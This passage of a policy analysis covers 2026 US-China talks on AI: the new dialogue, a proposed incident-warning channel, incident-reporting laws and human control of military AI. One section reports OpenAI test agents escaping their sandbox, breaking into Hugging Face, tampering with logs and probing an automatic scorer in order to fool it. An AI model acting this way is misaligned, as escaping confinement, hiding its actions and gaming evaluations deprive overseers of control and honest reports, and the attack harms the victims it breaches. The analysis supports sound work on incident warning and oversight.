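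AI was one item in a day of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, who describes the meeting as the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations and the first to include AI talks. Items raised in these consultations can reach the presidents quickly. Bessent and He settle what they can a few days before a summit, the presidents endorse the results, and the same two teams carry them out. The American proposal of 20 September became an announced agreement between the presidents in five days.

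### The September texts

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), he told Trump that the two sides could continue the AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Trump had recently dismissed fears that AI might threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

The governments did not issue a joint statement on AI. Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day China's State Council released its own list, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs also published as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

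| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
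| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |
| Related military items | Trump advocated arms control talks with China and Russia | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication |

The sentences on the dialogue and the channel are almost identical except for the name of the technology, so officials probably negotiated them together. The difference in name may matter little in practice, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and Bessent had spoken of an "AI dialogue" five days earlier. But researchers use the term more narrowly, and a government could exploit the ambiguity to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model.

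The texts' omissions matter more than their contents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The texts also do not specify how often the dialogue will meet, who will lead it or which risks it will cover. Neither covers the pace of development or intellectual property, although in April the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale.

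Trade talks at the same summit produced more definite results. The two sides agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the American text lists the kinds of goods, including children's car seats. Tariffs are easier to negotiate than AI risk because both governments already know how to measure and change them, while they have no comparable agreed list of AI dangers.

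### Economic officials in charge

In 2023 and 2024, diplomats largely handled AI. At Woodside, Xi's foreign minister supported the idea of an emergency line, and Remler of the State Department took part in the Geneva talks. In 2026 both governments gave the subject to their chief economic negotiators, who already met regularly and reported to their presidents.

This arrangement may avoid a repeat of Geneva. When Chinese officials raise export controls, they are now talking to people whose job includes trade disputes, so the complaint need not displace the discussion of risk. Bessent and He can also offer each other things outside AI, such as lower tariffs or steadier supplies of minerals. But either government could also refuse to move forward on AI safety until it gets an unrelated concession, and a serious trade dispute could halt the AI talks too.

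In the week of the Shenzhen summit in November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. China's Commerce Ministry responded on 1 December that the American rules were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. China had made a very similar complaint in Geneva, and the Commerce Ministry is also the ministry that speaks for the trade consultations.

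The negotiators also work in different institutions from the people who know most about the technology. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CAISI does that testing, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, not to Bessent's department. A White House task force deals with the companies on safety controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the task force met six companies on 3 December, and that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models.

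Treasury officials could bring such specialists to the dialogue, but neither government has said it will. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would probably need its own technical staff, perhaps from the existing AI safety institutes. Without them, officials might receive a warning quickly but not understand it.

The two countries discuss military matters through separate channels. Their armed forces are responsible for concluding the memorandum on crisis communication. Their officers also meet under an older arrangement for safety at sea, most recently in Shanghai on 18–20 November, while the leaders were gathering in Shenzhen. Economic officials leading a dialogue can refer a military question to the presidents, but they can't easily work out what the presidents' answer means for commanders.

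### Shenzhen and the November round

Before the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting there would advance the new dialogue. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also cautioned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

The main result on AI was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent made public in a CNBC interview after the trip. Neither government included it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. An oral understanding between presidents can still influence what their governments do, but officials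 who were not in the room have no agreed wording to follow.

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met again in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, states that both governments confirmed a second round for 27 November, led by Bessent and He, and that preparations were under way within the trade consultations. Their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants, partly online. But the report does not name an official as the source of the date.

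On 3 December the Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. By 4 December there was no public sign that the 27 November round had taken place. Lower-ranking officials may have met quietly, though both governments had been quick to publicise the first meeting.

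If there was no meeting, the two sides missed the date given in both September texts. They may not see it that way, because UDN describes the original commitment as a second round before the end of the year. A delay of a few weeks would matter little unless it meant that the subject gets attention only when the presidents are about to meet and want something to announce.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) says this would be their fourth meeting of the year, and Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* says they are expected to talk privately. Neither government had publicly placed AI on the agenda by 4 December. Trade is more pressing, since their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and Washington complains that China has not eased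 rare earth supplies as promised.

### How much to expect from the talks

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. On this view, more frequent or better-prepared meetings would not produce much more, because the obstacle is the competition between the two countries.

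Others see value in meeting regularly even without new agreements. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to improvise. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the personal warmth between the two presidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

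These views are compatible, and McGuire himself says that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim is for each side to explain how it sees the dangers of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. The Geneva talks did not achieve this modest aim.

Game theory suggests that such a conversation could help but would not be enough. In a stag hunt, where each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is, anything that makes each more confident of the other's care is useful. But a government that intends to race also gains if its rival is careful, so it would promise care whatever it planned to do, and its rival has little reason to believe the promise alone. Talks are more persuasive when officials exchange things the other side can test,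 such as an evaluation method or the details of an incident that both countries can observe.

The military maritime talks are a useful standard for a working channel, although ships and aircraft are much easier to observe than AI models. According to etnet's *《中美關係》中美海上軍事安全磋商機制相關會議上海舉行，就海空安全形勢務實交流* (2026), officers meeting in Shanghai reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air over the past year, and chose the topics for their working group in 2027. The AI dialogue does not yet have rules to review or a published programme for the coming year.

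## Warning each other of serious AI incidents

So far, the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 exists only as one sentence in each government's summary of their summit. The channel would be the last part of a warning system. A company first has to notice what its AI system has done and tell its own government, and an agency has to decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on. A named office then has to send a message that the other side can trust, question and answer.

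### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safety filters and confined them to a closed environment, but they found a way onto the internet. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July.

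Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. It told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were the attackers, and said so publicly on 21 July.

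OpenAI took a week after the attack's peak to discover its role, and it later admitted that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Even with a reporting law or a diplomatic line, a developer can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't noticed. Outsiders know even less about how quickly a Chinese developer would notice one. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observed that no Chinese company had disclosed a similar escape, though one may still have happened.

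Such incidents already cross borders. EconoTimes reports that one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during a test in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

### What companies have to report

Neither the United States nor China has a comprehensive national AI law. In the United States, the duty to report AI incidents comes from state laws. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents set much shorter reporting deadlines than the state laws do.

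| Rule | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve actual harm | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Operators of networks | Incidents above the lowest of four grades of severity | Four hours for most companies, one hour for critical infrastructure |

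California has a faster rule for emergencies. A developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident presents an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025).

The American definition of a serious AI incident is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use identical wording, and that three of their four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

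Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met all of these conditions, but they wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported that the agents had tampered with logs of what they did. That strengthens the case for deception, but the higher risk of catastrophe remains hard to prove. California's emergency services office, which receives the reports, concluded that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned who was responsible because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

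China's rules have a different gap because they are written mainly for operators of networks that have suffered harm. A Chinese company that is hacked might have to report it within hours, but it is less clear what a Chinese developer would have to do if its agent broke into someone else's network. The Free Press Journal reports that Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute on AI development strategy, has called for mandatory incident reporting.

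Neither system was designed to warn a foreign government. A fifteen-day deadline may suit a regulator that wants a considered report, but it is far too long for another country trying to work out who is attacking it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice at once and a full report after the emergency. They would also require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed.

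A report made to a state government also has to reach the federal government before it can be shared with China. Models that companies use internally are the most likely to surprise their developers, but Arnold and Llerena find that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what companies tell them about these models' risks.

### Deciding what deserves a warning

Bessent's proposal in September covered incidents that could affect national security, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026). Outside experts have suggested more specific criteria. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that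 shuts down a hospital.

A third definition comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another American research organisation. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh define an incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

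If an attack like the one on Hugging Face crossed a national border, it would easily meet Triolo's test. It would probably fail Chan's, and might fail Elmgren and Koh's, because nobody was hurt and the victim contained the damage. Negotiators who adopted one of these definitions without working through real cases could later disagree about the first serious incident.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Elmgren and Koh would exclude attacks clearly attributed to a state from the channel. This is sensible, because a government is unlikely to report its own attack. But in the first hours, nobody may know whether an incident is an accident or an attack. Sisson adds that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

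*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme. An official answers a series of questions about each incident, then decides whether to escalate it for international coordination, send an alert to share information, or discard it. Three kinds of event count as urgent before anyone confirms harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. This idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox.

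Gomez and colleagues tried the scheme on ten incidents. It escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. The Hugging Face attack came later, but under the scheme a loss of developer control should lead directly to escalation. The scheme also treats small incidents with a common cause as one large incident. This could matter for AI agents, because California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. However, the researchers designed the test to find incidents that a scheme would miss, so it provides little evidence of how many unnecessary warnings this scheme would produce.

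Gong wants the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and agree on a list of incidents they must report. Chan would have them start sharing information before they agree on that list. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he proposes "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about incidents of concern, beginning with what is already public. The two ideas work well in sequence, because officials who had discussed a dozen known cases, including Hugging Face, would be much better prepared to write Gong's list.

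### Who would send the message

The channel still needs an office in each country. Elmgren and Koh, writing soon after the Beijing summit in May, suggest that the State Department could lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI. The State Department already hosts the American centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Moscow, and CAISI is the government's main contact with frontier developers. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release.

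They prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. Their plan differs from the present arrangement, in which Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but the two are compatible because economic officials can negotiate the rules of a channel without staffing it at night.

The existing hotlines are a poor substitute. Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries, requires 48 hours' notice. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it, so officials who requested a call on detection would have been connected as the attack was ending. In 2024 Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggested that the two countries could agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines.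 That would be quicker to arrange, but it would not supply the technical staff that Triolo thinks the channel needs.

The message also needs proof of its origin. A forged warning could cause the panic that the channel is supposed to prevent, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown they could falsify records. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has a project, CATALINK, to build a crisis communications system that keeps working under stress.

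Early reports will contain mistakes, so the recipient must be able to ask questions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its account of the attack several times in July, including how long it had lasted. OpenAI at first believed its agents had been looking for the answers to the test. A month later, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. A first message should therefore state what the sender knows, what it doesn't know, and when it will write again.

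In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body for these exchanges. Its members would agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information routinely and review incidents afterward. They would include technical officials and industry representatives, who would be the most likely to know what to ask.

### If the target had been Chinese

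Suppose that OpenAI's agents had broken into a similar platform in China, and that everything else had happened on the same dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened, or what was due | What the channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks, and OpenAI is unaware of its role | A question from Beijing about an attack of unknown origin |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | A tentative notice that an American company is checking its systems |
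| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents are responsible | The first firm warning from Washington |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Further technical details |
| 23 July | New York's 72 hours would expire, if its law applied | |
| 4 August | California's 15 days would expire, if its law applied | |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | A corrected account and a joint review |

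The first message would probably have come from Beijing. The victim knew of the attack a week before OpenAI understood its own role, and under Chinese rules the authorities might have learned of it within hours. Washington could then have asked every American frontier developer to check its systems. No AI law required the companies to answer such a request, and this seems the most useful gap to close, because a quick search might have found the source days earlier.

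The US government's own warning would have been due on 20 July, within hours of OpenAI's discovery. If the channel had waited for California's deadline, the warning could have arrived two weeks after newspapers reported the incident.

During that first week, Beijing would have had reason to suspect the American government. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for warnings, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

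Washington could have sent a useful warning without giving away secrets such as the unreleased model's design and test results. It could have said that AI models under test had attacked the platform without human instruction, and specified when the attack began, whether it was over, which systems it had affected and whom to call. OpenAI (2026) published much of this on 21 July and in later updates, so a private message one day earlier would have revealed little more.

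Sharing information about software flaws is more delicate. The agents had used weaknesses that the software's makers did not know about, and a government that describes such a flaw to a rival before the makers repair it gives that rival a means of attack. OpenAI reported one such flaw to the company that makes the software. In warning Beijing, the US government could have said that a repair was under way and promised to share details afterward.

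Beijing would still have had to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack might also blame a runaway AI system. The best independent evidence came from METR and Redwood, more than five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had limited the period the two groups could study, and that they had agreed not to investigate whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Chinese officials would probably have wanted to know more.

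### What a warning gives away

A warning admits a failure and can show a rival what an unreleased model can do. The recipient can also use follow-up questions to gather intelligence. Elmgren and Koh would therefore make the channel voluntary and limit it to technical facts about the incident. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Companies may also tell Washington less if they expect their reports to end up in Beijing.

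A narrow channel that carries only information also suits the White House's politics, because it creates no authority over either country's companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

False alarms are harder to prevent. If each side reported every agent that strayed outside its test environment, officials would soon stop treating the messages as urgent. But if they reported only disasters, years might pass without a message, and staff would have no practice in handling one. Regular bulletins could carry the minor cases that Gomez and colleagues class as alerts, reserving the urgent line for the few that need an immediate response. Elmgren and Koh also recommend routine exchanges to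 keep the channel working.

### How earlier crisis lines performed

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The line, which carried written text, proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States sent aircraft toward the scene, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly let one side explain an alarming event before the other draws its own conclusion.

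The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing one another at close range, sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed on signals to use and manoeuvres to avoid, and their officers met every year to go over what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement lasted partly because the meetings were professional and attracted little publicity, and because both navies wanted to avoid losing ships by accident.

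The United States and China adopted a similar arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in 1998. It has been less reliable. Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. Global Times (2026) reports that officers met for the talks in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, and that a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

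Emergency lines have worked less well. Elmgren and Koh report that American calls to Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

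In 2023 the equipment worked, but China chose not to talk. Elmgren and Koh say the best protection against such silence, and against demands for concessions in return for taking part, is a shared belief that both countries gain from the channel. Kelly made a similar case to Chinese counterparts before the May summit. Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* describes common cause on AI risks as a strategic choice and "not a concession".

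An AI incident may also be easier to discuss than the balloon and the other earlier crises, which each began with an act by one country's armed forces or government. In those crises, accepting a call could look like accepting the caller's explanation. A government calling about an AI system that has escaped a company's control would be reporting a problem that it also wants to stop. This advantage would shrink if Beijing suspected a cover story, or if the incident happened during a dispute over Taiwan.

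Written notices would help somewhat, because a government can read a message even when it refuses to talk. Johnson told Kosygin in writing, without a telephone call, where American aircraft were going. The two governments could agree that each will send a short notice even when other contacts are suspended, and that the other side's duty office will always confirm receipt. Either government could still leave follow-up questions unanswered, and the first message after an incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably get some facts wrong.

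## Keeping humans in control of military decisions

American and Chinese presidents have twice agreed that people should stay in control when armed forces use AI. This limit is easy to agree on because it is simple to state, it doesn't slow anyone's research, and no commander wants to lose control of his own weapons. But it is among the hardest limits to verify, because a missile flies the same way whether an officer or a program ordered the launch, and a weapon that requires human approval today may need only a software update to fire without it.

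### The 2024 statement and the 2026 understanding

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its own written summary of the meeting. The statement covers only that decision, not the sensors and software used to warn leaders of an attack, or conventional strikes that might destroy the other side's nuclear forces. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, Xiao (2026), a law professor in Beijing, would go further and prohibit any integration of nuclear weapons with autonomous systems. This would ban, for example, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that steers itself for days after launch, which the Lima statement would permit if a president ordered the launch.

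The United States had already adopted the principle for its own forces. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024 Biden's rules on AI in national security banned any use of the technology that would remove that person. Under Trump, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which appears to include the ban. The new memorandum's public text does not restate the ban, though it provides for a classified annex that might. Under a law from December 2024, American policy still requires human action in carrying out a nuclear order. China has published much less about its procedures.

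The November 2026 understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because the American account rests on Bessent's television interview of 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways with different meanings. "SI" is his term for AI.

| Who | Wording | What it would cover |
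|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision in which AI has a part |
| Bessent | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions, perhaps including steps within a campaign |
| Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of a major operation |
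| Xi, according to Xinhua | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | AI in general, with no mention of armed forces |

Bessent's first version would apply even to an AI-generated schedule for delivering an army's fuel, while his last would let a machine run a war once a person had started it.

The Chinese wording comes from the state news agency Xinhua, via Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It describes something Xi called for and does not report that Trump agreed. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so the Chinese text is not evidence of a new agreement in Shenzhen. Such summaries are short and selective, so it is not a denial of one either. Trump said on 20 November that he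 and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but Washington would struggle to hold Beijing to wording that Beijing has never published.

### What counts as major, and what counts as control

An action's target is a better test of whether it is major than its size. A single drone that sinks a coastguard vessel in the South China Sea could start a war, while the loss of a hundred drones over open water might not. The two governments could treat an action as major if it uses force against the other's territory, crewed ships and aircraft, or nuclear command systems. They would also have to decide whether a cyberattack on a power grid counts.

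The United States and China would have to specify whether a person must approve each strike, a list of targets or a whole campaign. An officer who approves 500 targets at dawn has been involved in all 500 strikes, even if a machine chooses the weapon and when to strike, and even if civilians have moved into some of the buildings by noon.

American doctrine describes a future with a smaller role for people. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the document, a human currently initiates actions, but in future systems AI would initiate them while a human monitors, and the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that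 the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice rather than possible future systems. But an agreement would have to settle whether someone who only monitors is "involved".

An officer who approves every strike may still contribute little to the decision if a machine has ranked the options. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested such reliance in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an algorithm. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust the advice, while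 those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. The most knowledgeable were less prone to either error. The study supports training for officers, but its participants were civilians in no danger, so it does not show how officers would behave in combat.

### A missile warning with eight minutes to decide

Suppose sensors at an American base in the western Pacific show 20 missiles approaching from China, eight minutes from impact. The crew needs one minute to confirm the tracks and two to brief the commander and relay an order, and it must launch interceptors at least three minutes before impact. That leaves the commander two minutes to think. An AI system ranks three options from best to worst: intercept the missiles and destroy their launchers on the Chinese mainland, only intercept the missiles, or wait for data from a second radar.

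Automatic interception would be fairly easy to justify because it protects the base, and a false alarm would usually waste only some interceptors. But a false alarm can also kill people. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after the system classified the aircraft as a missile.

Striking the mainland is a major action on any reading of Bessent's words. If the commander presses "confirm", a human has been involved. The commander can't recheck the radar data in two minutes, so their main contribution is judging whether China would attack today.

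That judgement matters a great deal. Suppose the system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 days without an attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (a calm period) | 1% |
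| 1 in 1,000 (a dispute) | 50% |
| 1 in 100 (a severe crisis) | 91% |

The screen may look the same in all three cases, and a commander who remembers that the system is "99% accurate" could badly misread it in the first two. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five American missiles. He correctly reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. His reasoning drew on knowledge about American intentions that was not in the satellite data.

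A useful rule would protect that kind of reasoning. It could allow automatic interception but require a named senior officer to approve any strike on the other country's territory, after confirmation from a second, independent sensor. It would also have to forbid approval in advance, or the officer could sign a standing order for a machine to carry out days later. Some launchers might escape while the officer waits, and a government that won't accept that risk accepts human control only when decisions aren't urgent.

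### The rules that already exist

The most detailed public rule is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which binds the Pentagon but no other country. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that an operator has selected (DefenseScoop, 2023). Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, so the interceptors in the example would not need this approval.

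The directive requires all these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had kept this ambiguity from the 2012 version when it could have removed it. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

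Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon has resisted limits set by its suppliers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. It sued after the administration tried to stop federal agencies from using its model, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while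 protecting Americans* (2026).

China supports human control in principle but defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it listed the features of a fully autonomous lethal weapon, including no human involvement throughout its task, no means of stopping it, and the ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with an off switch could escape a ban based on this definition, even if its operator barely supervised it. A 2022 paper separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones that stay under human control. China's 2021 position paper on military AI also urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage. Beijing has not published a rule for its own forces as detailed as the American directive.

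International texts have done little to bring the two countries together. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It calls for legal reviews, testing, training to prevent over-reliance on machines, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, have each produced a separate text, but neither these texts nor the declaration is legally binding.

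| Text | United States | China | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Humans stay responsible for decisions |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | In favour | Abstained | States submit their views for a UN report |
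| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Humans control nuclear decisions, among other measures |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 20 principles, including clear chains of command |

Two months after declining the Seoul blueprint, China agreed to very similar wording on nuclear weapons in Lima. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or it may prefer to make such promises directly to Washington. Either would be a reason to prefer a short bilateral text. American support for multilateral rules has also weakened. The United States supported a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but voted against one in 2025.

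### Evidence from simulated crises

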